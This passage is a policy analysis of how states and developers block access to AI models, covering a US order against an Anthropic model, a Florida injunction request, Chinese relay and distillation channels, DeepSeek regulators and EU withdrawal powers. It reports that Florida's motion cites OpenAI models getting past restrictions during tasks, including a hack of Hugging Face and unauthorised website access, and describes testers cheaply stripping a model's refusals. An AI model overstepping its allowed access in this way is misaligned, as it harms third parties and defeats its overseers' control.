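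The June order had almost none of these features. It rested on a report from one company that both invested in and competed with Anthropic. The letter did not explain the danger, and Anthropic had no standard it could meet to have the order lifted. Anthropic complained about the process but repeated that the government should be able to stop unsafe models. Some safety advocates took the same position. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group ARI, said the government must be able to block advanced models in extraordinary situations, but that this decision did not follow a clear and impartial process.

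The executive order of 2 June was voluntary and explicitly ruled out a licensing system, yet ten days later the Commerce Department required a licence for two models. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and argued that it undercut efforts to govern AI internationally. Volatility also makes the threat of exclusion less credible, because a developer that wants to avoid the next order needs to know what would cause it. In June, neither a successful government test nor, on Anthropic's account, an official approval was enough to avoid one.

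Anthropic's position looked more cautious by the autumn. In October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the government would have to prove in court that a catastrophe was imminent before it could block a model. The bill would not require licences for the companies that test models, and it would override some state laws. Safety advocates said it was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

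The advocates' objection to the court test seems right if the aim is to make companies comply. In June Anthropic had proposed that an outside finding of unacceptable risk could be enough. Proof of an imminent catastrophe is much harder to get, especially before a model's release, when the only evidence is test results. A company would rarely expect the government to succeed, so it would have little to fear. But under that test a judge would almost certainly have refused the order against Fable 5 on the evidence made public, which may be part of what Anthropic wanted. A court could offer the same protection with a lower threshold, such as whether independent testers had found a serious risk that the developer had not fixed.

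Congress had several other proposals before it. The Great American AI Act is a broad federal bill whose 45 sections cover subjects from national security risks to teaching AI in schools, according to LawAI. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were separately negotiating a bipartisan safety bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) quoted sources in September who thought this bill was the only proposal with a chance of passing before 2027. The senators came close to introducing it, but disagreements with Anthropic put the deal on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk. A company that publicly supports a blocking power can still greatly influence how usable that power is.

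### Florida's request for an injunction

Florida has tried to get a similar result using existing consumer law. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that the company had misrepresented ChatGPT's safety and released it without proper safeguards. On 28 September he asked for a temporary injunction, a court order that would apply during the case. It would stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing new models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

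According to *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026), the motion lists cases in which OpenAI's models got past restrictions while carrying out tasks, including a hack of the download site Hugging Face and unauthorised access to an Australian health department's website. It cites reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour, most of which are not known to have caused harm. It also alleges that OpenAI collects personal data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

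The request to keep minors off ChatGPT in Florida would be a market exclusion limited to one age group in one state, and OpenAI could comply by checking ages. As with the laws on pornography, teenagers could get around it by using a VPN or another chatbot. The request to stop the development of new models would affect users everywhere, as the Fable 5 order did. But a judge may doubt that a law against deceptive sales to Floridians can control how a Californian company trains its models.

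OpenAI replied that it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". It had already paused training of its most capable models on 20 September and resumed on 1 October with tighter controls, as it later explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The pause weakened the argument that only a court could make OpenAI slow down, although a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes. Earlier in September, a federal judge had sent Florida's lawsuit back to the state courts (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). Digital Policy Alert (2026) still listed the request for an injunction as undecided in mid-November.

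## American AI services inside China

China blocks most foreign chatbots, and Anthropic and OpenAI refuse to serve users there. This makes China a good test of how well a state and a developer can block access to a hosted model when both want to. The Chinese state mostly wants to control what its public reads and where its data goes, while the American companies mostly cite national security and the protection of their technology, so model safety is not the main aim of either side.

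### What China requires

China's Interim Measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. They require any company offering such a service to the Chinese public to follow content rules, including upholding "core socialist values". If the service could sway public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under a February 2024 technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of test questions it is not supposed to answer. No leading American chatbot is known to have completed the assessment and filing.

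The Measures also let the regulator direct other bodies to block foreign services that break the rules. China's national filtering system, often called the Great Firewall, blocks ChatGPT and most of Google's services. However, the Measures exempt organisations that use AI without offering it to the public, so a Chinese software firm apparently doesn't break them if its engineers write code with an American model.

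### What the American companies forbid

OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in mainland China. In June 2024 it told developers there that it would start blocking API traffic from unsupported regions on 9 July, but didn't give a detailed explanation. Anthropic has never offered Claude in mainland China either.

On 4 September 2025 Anthropic went further and barred any company, wherever it is based, that is more than 50% owned by companies from China or another unsupported region. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), it said that Chinese firms had kept using Claude through foreign subsidiaries, and that Chinese law could compel these firms to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports an executive's estimate that the rule would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of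 dollars, so the company is presumably serious about it.

But Anthropic does not oppose all Chinese use on principle. *A Brief History of Claude Bans* (Yuan, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2025 that an API could serve China for drug development or energy while excluding military uses. It also reports that by October 2026 Claude's payment page accepted UnionPay, the Chinese card network, and listed China as a billing region. UnionPay has cardholders all over Asia, which could explain why Anthropic accepts it, but listing China as a billing region is odd because Anthropic does not sell there.

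### How much gets through

Most of the known leakage passes through relays. A relay is a reseller that holds accounts with American AI companies and forwards its customers' requests, so the AI companies do not learn who or where those customers are. The security firm Team Cymru has found more than 80,000 relay servers that help users in China (Markovic 2026, *80,000 relay servers help users in China*). The first 10,867 were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting provider had more than about 11% of them. A state that wanted to stop relays through their hosting providers would have to deal with hundreds of providers.

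The number of servers is a poor guide to the number of users. Team Cymru saw more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong upload about 14 terabytes to one cluster of 304 relays in eight days. But only 17 of the relays sent data straight to Anthropic, about 81 gigabytes in all. The rest of the data may have gone through further intermediaries or to other companies' models.

Anthropic's own figures are large but cover the whole world. Yuan reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. According to Anthropic's share prospectus, 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to have broken its rules. Yuan puts that revenue at $1.65–2.31 billion and believes Chinese users contributed a considerable part. That is plausible, but the figure includes every kind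 of violation in every country and leaves out Chinese customers Anthropic never caught. Nobody has a good estimate of leakage as a share of Chinese demand, because nobody knows how much people in China would use Claude if they could buy it legally.

Anthropic has published more precise numbers on distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, but Anthropic forbids competitors from distilling Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accused three Chinese developers of using a combined total of about 24,000 false accounts to do so. In a June letter to two senators, it accused Alibaba of a larger campaign using almost 25,000 false accounts (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*).

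| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | When Anthropic made the accusation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | June 2026 |

The Alibaba campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June, averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day, and was bigger than the three earlier campaigns combined. It took place even though Anthropic had by then barred Chinese-owned firms, announced better detection and, in April, begun asking some users for government identity documents.

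These numbers come from a company that competes with the ones it accuses and has lobbied for tighter export controls on China. But Lawfare, a site on law and national security, notes that OpenAI and Google also reported distillation in February, with Google citing an attack of 100,000 queries. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions, according to Just Security, a similar site. Team Cymru could not see what the relays' customers were asking, so it could not confirm that any of them were distilling.

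### The American accusations and the Chinese replies

In April 2026 the White House accused China of industrial-scale distillation and complained, among other things, that the copies can lose the original's guardrails, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Anthropic makes the same argument, which is the closest either side comes to a concern about the safety of the models.

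On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. Moonshot had allegedly used 18 American models, including Claude Fable 5, then three months old. The agencies said they were worried that better Chinese models would strengthen China's military and its ability to carry out cyberattacks (Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*).

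The agencies were more careful about the Chinese state's role, saying only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes this wording and also criticises the recommendation that developers quietly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. A customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

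China's foreign ministry called the advisory "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The commerce ministry gave a longer answer on 9 September, which Xinhua published as *Commerce Ministry responds to US advisory on distillation* (2026). The ministry said distillation was a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and that American developers had distilled Chinese models. It threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies. It also complained that some American companies were abusing their market position by writing broad regional restrictions into their user agreements.

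That last complaint counts against the idea that both sides want the API closed. China blocks ChatGPT, yet its commerce ministry objects when American companies turn Chinese customers away. The most likely explanation is that the state wants to keep foreign chatbots from the public but is willing to let Chinese developers use foreign models. If so, the two sides agree on excluding ordinary users but disagree about the software firms and AI labs that the American companies most want to keep out.

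How much the labs gained is disputed. According to the agencies' summary in Intelligence Community News, distillation lets Chinese models keep closing the gap with American ones without the usual research costs. In its reply, published by Xinhua, the commerce ministry said the accusations had no basis in fact or law. The labs still have whatever they gained, because a banned account cuts an ordinary user off from the service but leaves a distiller with all the answers it collected.

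### China's action against relays in 2026

In May 2026 the operator of a relay in Shanghai announced that he was closing it. Police had detained him for 37 days for illegally obtaining access to models, and he expected to be convicted, according to China Newsweek's *Is This "Easy Money" Business Going Cold?* (2026). A lawyer told the magazine that bypassing a foreign platform's access controls could count as breaking into a computer system under Chinese criminal law. On that reading, Chinese police were enforcing an American company's restrictions, whether or not they meant to.

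On 8 June the Ministry of State Security warned developers that relays could lead to leaks of private data, illicit data sales and unauthorised transfers abroad, as Jiang (2026) reports in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*. But it acknowledged that some relays were legitimate and advised developers to choose authorised platforms. It did not tell them to stop using foreign models.

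The ministry had good reason to worry about users. China Newsweek reported that researchers tested more than 400 relays and found nine that inserted malicious code into their responses. Some relays also charge for a leading model but supply a cheaper one, so part of the apparent leakage does not involve American models.

TMTPost's August column *The Life and Death of AI Relays* gives traders' rough estimate that 60–70% of the relays people could find online then vanished within three months. The column also explains that this may mean little, because many small relays last only one to three months anyway and come back under a new name, and because more than 70% of the relay sites a security team revisited after half a year no longer opened. Without a count from before May, it is hard to say how many closed because of the police.

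Prices suggest that supply recovered or never fell much. Before the crackdown, relays commonly sold access for a tenth of the official price or less, and a few charged only 3%. One operator told China Newsweek that his supplier now demanded a business licence and that authorised access would cost more. But in October *China's Token Grey Market* (Ahn, 2026), citing The Information, described a Beijing office building where six of about thirty tenants were reselling American models, still at about 10% of list price. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) also described a rapidly growing trade. These are scattered quotes for products of uncertain quality, so a moderate price rise could have gone unnoticed, though a collapse in supply would have been harder to miss.

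### Who is kept out

Identity and payment checks ought to work best on large companies, which have known owners, sign contracts and have secrets to protect. The evidence partly supports this. Large Chinese firms rarely use relays because they do not want to show strangers their code, according to Xinzhiyuan's *Anthropic Plans to Close All Underground Channels* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. Ant Group and ByteDance reportedly reached Claude through foreign subsidiaries and cloud services (Chang, *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, 2026). Anthropic and its cloud partners can check subsidiaries and corporate accounts, and a wave of bans followed in late June and July. Leiphone's *AWS and Microsoft China Hit by Wave of Claude Bans* reported more bans in September, so the July bans had not ended this kind of use.

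Alibaba is also a very large company, and if Anthropic is right, people connected with it ran the biggest distillation campaign. How easily a customer can be excluded therefore depends less on its size than on its willingness to hide. A firm that wants Claude for its staff, with invoices and technical support, is fairly easy to exclude, but a lab that wants a few million answers can get them through false accounts.

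The checks work less well on casual users than one might expect. They stop people in Shanghai from signing up directly, and some long-standing customers have lost their accounts without warning. But relays advertise on short-video apps and charge very little, and some sellers offer accounts that have supposedly already passed the identity check. Yuan mentions a user who took no precautions and still had three working accounts. Payment checks have another weakness because cryptocurrency helps sustain the relay trade, according to Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026). (Chainalysis sells software for tracing cryptocurrency.) Good domestic chatbots may keep more casual users away from Claude than any of the checks do.

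Cooperation from the developer still seems to matter more than the network filter. China has some of the world's most capable filtering equipment, but a relay's customers connect to an ordinary server whose address may change from month to month, so the filter has little to identify it by. Anthropic can examine accounts, payments and patterns of use, and can cut off everyone using an account at once. The comparison is imperfect because China may not have tried very hard to filter relays that its own developers depend on. Cooperation was also not enough by itself. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, a House committee found in April 2026 that Chinese users had kept their access through resellers and other intermediaries after American labs tightened their controls.

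When a developer blocks one country, relays buy access in the countries where the service is still open. The US order against Fable 5 left no such gap, because Anthropic could not check users' nationality and switched the model off for everyone. To block one country reliably while serving the rest, a developer would have to verify its customers everywhere, and it would misjudge some of them. In the first half of 2026, users appealed about 398,000 of Anthropic's bans, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 of them.

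## DeepSeek and other open-weight models

Anthropic can close an account in Shanghai because it controls the servers that run Claude. DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, gave up that kind of control over its R1 model in January 2025 by publishing the weights under a licence that lets anyone run, change or sell the model. It also offered R1 as a free chatbot hosted in China. Regulators in Italy, South Korea and Germany soon acted against the chatbot, but none of them tried to restrict the weights, which companies around the world kept downloading and hosting.

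### Italy

On 28 January 2025 Italy's Garante, the privacy regulator that had suspended ChatGPT in 2023, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. According to Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it. The Garante confirmed that the app was gone but found that registered users could still log in through the website. On 30 January it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy.

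The Garante had little to threaten DeepSeek with. The company had no offices outside China, charged nothing for the chatbot and ran no advertising campaigns in Italy, according to a decision by Italy's competition authority, AGCM (2025). OpenAI, by contrast, had been about to open a European office. The Garante also didn't list changes DeepSeek could make to have the order lifted, though it might have done so, as it did for OpenAI, if DeepSeek had cooperated.

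*DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) reports that the order was still in force after a year, and the Garante is not known to have lifted it since. Italians could still use DeepSeek, because the Garante ordered the company to stop but did not order internet providers to block it. When AGCM tested the web chat in December 2025, the chatbot answered in Italian.

AGCM opened its own case in April 2025 because it thought DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that the chatbot can make things up. This time DeepSeek cooperated, although less than a year earlier it had told another Italian regulator that it was not in the Italian market. It attended a hearing and offered permanent warnings in Italian, terms of service in Italian for anyone with an Italian IP address, and technical work to reduce the errors. AGCM accepted the offer, according to Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance's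 *Transparency Of Information And Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### South Korea

DeepSeek launched its chatbot in South Korea on 15 January 2025 with a privacy policy in Chinese and English only. The country's privacy regulator, the PIPC, soon asked how the company handled data, and on 31 January DeepSeek admitted that it had overlooked Korean law in its worldwide launch. On 15 February DeepSeek removed the app from Korean app stores on the PIPC's recommendation. As is usual with such removals, existing users kept the app and the service still worked on computers, according to PBS's *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek’s AI apps due to privacy concerns*.

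The PIPC found that DeepSeek had sent the text of users' prompts, without their consent, to Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The PIPC estimated that improper transfers abroad might have affected about 1.5 million users, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). That figure looks like the app's 50,000 daily users multiplied by 30 days, which would count someone who used it every day 30 times.

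DeepSeek fixed most of the problems before the PIPC published its findings. It named a representative in Korea, let users keep their prompts out of training, wrote a Korean privacy policy and added age checks. On 10 April it stopped sending prompts to Volcano. The PIPC issued its recommendations on 24 April, including one to delete the data already sent. Reuters' *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension* (2025) reported that the app returned to Korean stores four days later. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* said DeepSeek had partially accepted the recommendations. The PIPC planned follow-up inspections at least twice a year.

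### Berlin

On 6 May 2025 the Berlin Data Protection Commissioner (2025) asked DeepSeek to remove its app from German stores, stop sending personal data to China, or meet the GDPR's conditions for doing so. DeepSeek did none of these. On 27 June the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act. The two companies had to review the complaint but did not have to agree with it.

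Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back* reports that Google said it did not intend to remove the DeepSeek app and that Apple had not answered by August. The app was still in both companies' German stores in January 2026. The notice was unlikely to make them remove it because it didn't threaten fines, and both companies had put TikTok back in their American stores despite a law that threatened enormous ones.

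Apple and Google also had a legal reason to hesitate. Christakis and Raj point out that under European guidelines, data that a foreign company collects directly from its users do not count as a "transfer" abroad, and Berlin's complaint relied on the rules for transfers. DeepSeek may have broken other parts of the GDPR, but app stores are poorly placed to decide that. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* warns that such notices could leave Apple and Google to judge complicated privacy disputes, and could make an app illegal in one EU country and acceptable in another.

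### Why DeepSeek obeyed some regulators

| Regulator | Main demand | DeepSeek's response | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, privacy | Stop processing Italians' data | Denied that EU law applied | Order in force, website reachable |
| South Korea, privacy | Korean policy, consent, no prompts to Volcano | Did most of it in ten weeks | App available |
| Greece, privacy | Appoint a representative in the EU | Appointed one within a week | Settled |
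| Berlin, privacy | Leave the stores or change how data go to China | Did not comply | App still in German stores |
| Italy, competition | Clearer warnings about false answers | Offered Italian warnings and terms | Offer accepted |

Christakis and Raj suggest three reasons why DeepSeek cooperated more in Korea than in Europe. The PIPC had a record of tough enforcement and had once ordered the destruction of AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. Korean law also tied foreign companies more closely to a local representative, and DeepSeek may have valued the Korean market more than any single European one. They add that DeepSeek had fewer than 200 employees and was facing a dozen regulators at once, so understaffing may explain some of its failures in Europe.

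The burden of each demand explains the pattern at least as well. In both Europe and Korea, DeepSeek agreed to translate documents, add warnings, appoint a representative and stop using one cloud supplier. It did not agree to stop storing Europeans' data in China, which would have meant running servers elsewhere. Telegram similarly deleted channels for Russia but would not hand over its encryption keys. Since DeepSeek's chatbot was free everywhere, losing the Korean market cannot have cost it much immediate revenue either. It probably cared more about its reputation and future business.

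### What happened to the weights

Downloads of DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face rose by 960% in the nine months after R1's release, according to an evaluation by the US testing body CAISI. Christakis and Raj cite this figure and conclude that the regulators had no discernible effect on DeepSeek's growth worldwide. The figure shows that people kept downloading the weights, but it doesn't measure how many people used them, since a single download may serve one person or a million. It also counts growth from when R1 was new and isn't broken down by country.

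Other companies also quickly began hosting the model. Microsoft added R1 to its cloud catalogue the day before Italy's order, and Amazon offered it within days. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity published a version it had retrained to answer questions that the original avoided because of Chinese censorship. Microsoft forbade its own employees to use DeepSeek's app, which was consistent with hosting the model because the app sends data to China and a copy on Microsoft's servers does not.

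For a privacy regulator, then, this kind of use is hardly leakage. An Italian who leaves DeepSeek's website for a copy of R1 on a European server has done what the Garante wanted. But if a government is concerned about what the model can do, it doesn't matter whose server the model runs on, and a copy without safeguards is worse than the original.

Removing safeguards has become cheap. The newest open-weight model from Z.ai, the Chinese company formerly called Zhipu, refused about 95% of harmful requests. Testers reduced that to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400, according to a November 2026 report by the Republican chairmen of two House committees, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). According to the report itself (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), an American developer found that the model could write complete cyberattack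 code about as well as Mythos Preview, which had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

The chairmen also cite public reports that somebody broke into several of South Korea's largest banks in the autumn of 2026 with a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The PIPC had obtained nearly everything it asked of DeepSeek, but its settlement covered privacy policies and data transfers. If the attacker was running downloaded weights, neither the PIPC nor DeepSeek could have switched them off.

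Microsoft's researchers found that few people in North America and Europe use DeepSeek's service. They put its market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 43% in Russia and 11–18% in several African countries. Christakis and Raj attribute the low use in the West partly to regulators. That seems to overstate the regulators' influence, since the public could still use DeepSeek legally in the United States and easily in Germany. Westerners also had plenty of other chatbots, whereas American services were restricted or absent in Russia and Belarus. In parts of Africa, DeepSeek was attractive because it was free and came preinstalled on some Chinese phones.

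### Where a state can still act

A state that cannot recall the copies can put pressure on the companies that distribute or use them.

| Where the state acts | Who bears most of the cost | What escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Download sites | The sites, and researchers who use them | Existing copies, mirrors, Chinese sites such as ModelScope |
| Cloud hosts | Hosts and their customers | Private machines, foreign clouds |
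| Businesses that deploy the model | Those businesses | Individuals, criminals, models hidden in other products |
| Public procurement | Agencies and their contractors | Nearly all private use |
| The developer's next release | The developer and its would-be users | Every earlier version |

Cloud hosts are a useful chokepoint for the full R1, because it has 671 billion parameters and needs a server with several expensive AI chips. But DeepSeek also released much smaller models trained on R1's answers, and the smallest run on an ordinary laptop. A host may also not know what its customers are running. If a customer rents bare machines and loads a renamed, retrained copy, the host would have to inspect the customer's files to find out.

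Businesses can also use a Chinese model without knowing it, because a supplier has built a product on one. Anysphere, the American company that makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model Composer 2 on a base model from China's Moonshot AI. The public learned of this only after an independent developer recognised the original, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). A Cursor customer trying to obey a ban on Chinese models could have broken it unknowingly. A state would therefore need rules on disclosing a model's origin before it could fairly punish anyone for using a banned model.

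Foreign governments have little direct control over a developer's next release, but they can make it more expensive. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China. It could also stop American companies from selling training data to Chinese labs. Forbes put that trade at about $500 million a year, a figure the House chairmen repeat but do not confirm. American suppliers would lose that income at once, while Chinese labs might be able to buy data elsewhere.

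### American measures against Chinese models

Early American proposals ranged from banning DeepSeek on government phones to imprisoning importers. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to prohibit imports of Chinese AI technology. Critics noted that downloading DeepSeek's weights might count as an import, and that the penalties went up to 20 years in prison. The bill, which did not become law, would have been very hard to enforce against individuals and would have made criminals of researchers studying the model's risks.

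Restrictions on government use went much further. In 2025, the Defense Department, NASA, the Energy Department, Congress and several states limited or banned DeepSeek on their own systems, as did other governments, including those of Australia and the Czech Republic. A bipartisan bill introduced in February 2025 would have banned the app on all federal devices, and the No Adversarial AI Act, introduced that June, would have kept federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models more generally.

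By July 2026 the US government also wanted to restrict companies' use of Chinese models, according to a CNBC report cited by Cooper (2026). In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). But Zhou (*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026) reported that there was still no general ban in October, and that the government had not acted on calls to put more Chinese developers on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, over distillation.

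The Entity List would be a weak tool for this purpose. It restricts exports to a listed firm but not downloads from it. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, and American developers can still use its models, which were popular on OpenRouter in the summer of 2026.

The House chairmen's report of 20 November 2026 made 12 recommendations. They would bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow exceptions, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure such as power and water. They also include a standard for tracing where a model comes from, an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product, systematic testing of Chinese models, and a national effort to build American open-weight models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the same main proposals. None of these proposals would forbid an ordinary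 company from using a Chinese model for ordinary work.

The chairmen compare Chinese models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen argue that AI models will be harder to remove, because a technician can find a radio on a tower but may not recognise a renamed model.

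They are right about finding the models, but their own evidence suggests that replacing the models is easier. DoorDash, the food delivery company, told them that it would need up to six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, and that it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately. DoorDash has an interest in appearing flexible, and a hospital or power company might need much longer. Still, changing software usually costs less than sending crews to rebuild thousands of radio sites.

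### What American businesses use and pay

Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading open-model site in the year before the report, according to Bot Mutiny's summary. The chairmen attribute this to low prices, easy customisation and good performance. In the latest independent ranking they consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on US servers. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, each with computing and operating costs of at least $5,000. The resulting minimum of $125,000 is trivial for a company of its size, but its actual spending could be far higher.

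Airbnb and DoorDash paid the Chinese developers nothing. IANS notes that spending figures can therefore show little about how widely businesses use these models. A survey of what companies pay AI developers would miss Airbnb's use of Qwen, because the money goes to whoever runs the servers.

A ban on commercial use would therefore mostly hurt American companies. Alibaba would lose no payments from Airbnb, while Airbnb would have to pay for another model and test it. Anysphere would have to rebuild its main product. Chinese industry experts made the same argument in *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), an article in Global Times, a state newspaper with an obvious interest in the matter. The argument is sound for now and applies even more to start-ups, which have less money to spend on switching.

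However, the cost to domestic companies is not a decisive objection, because governments make companies pay for safety when they would otherwise leave the risk to others. Mark Montgomery of the think tank FDD told Smalley that businesses choose the lower price and ignore security. If he is right, making them pay to switch prevents a real harm, but that harm needs to be shown for each kind of use. The chairmen accept that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending data directly to China. They also cite research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. That research is a good reason to test coding assistants carefully, but it does little to justify stopping Airbnb from using such a model to summarise phone calls.

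### China's draft export controls

China may restrict the supply of its models before other countries restrict their use. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). The draft would control overseas deployment of restricted models but let foreigners keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs.

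The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. This is sensible, since neither China nor Italy can recall R1. New open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing procedure. The ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

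Much depends on how often the ministry would refuse a licence. Two weeks before the draft, Fedasiuk (2026) argued in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* that China's most powerful models were unlikely to stay freely downloadable. The House chairmen also mention reports that Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to its most advanced models. But China's government has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and it benefits from open models even without foreign sales. *Two Loops*, by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, argues that cheap open models help Chinese factories and logistics companies adopt AI, which produces data for improving the models. Simplified licensing looks like an attempt to keep those benefits while gaining the power to hold back a particular model.

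The developer's home government has far more control over open weights than any other government, because it can act before anyone downloads them. It can also allow only hosted access, which would let it cut off foreign users later. If it wants the weights released, other governments can only deal with the consequences.

### Whether blocking commercial use is enough

Critics of excluding an open-weight model from the market usually argue that anyone who wants it will keep it. Supporters usually reply that most use is commercial, and that companies with lawyers, auditors and cloud contracts will obey a ban even if hobbyists do not. Both are probably right, so the value of a ban depends on whether the harm comes from users who would obey it.

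The invented example at the start had a harm of 300, losses to users of 150 and losses from retaliation of 100. Suppose a state gets cloud hosts and businesses to drop an open-weight model, and this ends 60% of its use. If the harm is spread evenly over that use, the ban prevents 180 of it. The losses total 190, with 90 falling on users and 100 coming from retaliation, so the ban is worthwhile if the state values its reputation for firmness at more than 10. If half of the harm instead comes from a few attackers who run their own copies, the ban prevents only 90 for the same losses, and the state must value its reputation at more than 100.

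A ban on commercial use therefore makes most sense against harms that businesses cause by accident, such as insecure code in widely used software. It does little to stop deliberate attacks, the danger the chairmen describe in most detail. The money might be better spent on defending the banks against such attacks.

Blocking commercial use would also remove most of the revenue an open-weight model generates, but as long as the developer gives the model away, that revenue goes mainly to cloud hosts and companies like Anysphere.

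Chinese open-weight developers may be becoming more vulnerable to market exclusion. According to the House chairmen, new licences for some Chinese models require certain large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A developer that collects fees from American companies has American revenue to lose, and its customers have contracts that a regulator can find. If Chinese developers also keep their best models on their own servers, whether by choice or because Beijing refuses a licence, foreign governments will again be dealing with hosted models that somebody can switch off.

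## The EU's power to withdraw an AI model from its market

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to ask the developer of a general-purpose AI model, wherever the developer is based, to withdraw it from the EU market of about 450 million people. The Commission has mentioned this power publicly but has not used it.

### What Article 93 allows

The European Commission's *Article 93*, the current text of the relevant part of the AI Act, lists three kinds of request that the Commission may make "where necessary and appropriate":

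- Meet basic duties, such as documenting the model, having a copyright policy and, for most foreign developers, appointing a representative in the EU.
- Reduce a systemic risk, if the Commission's own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about one.
- Restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

Systemic risks are the large-scale harms that the most capable models might cause. Examples in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control.

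Other articles let the Commission gather evidence. It can demand documents and then commission an independent evaluation with access to the model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*, which summarises an analysis by Joel Christoph of the Harvard Kennedy School. A developer that refuses a request, including one to withdraw a model, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

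Before making a request under Article 93, the Commission's AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and declare the matter closed. This gives the developer some assurance that compliance will end the threat, an assurance Telegram never had in Russia's second block.

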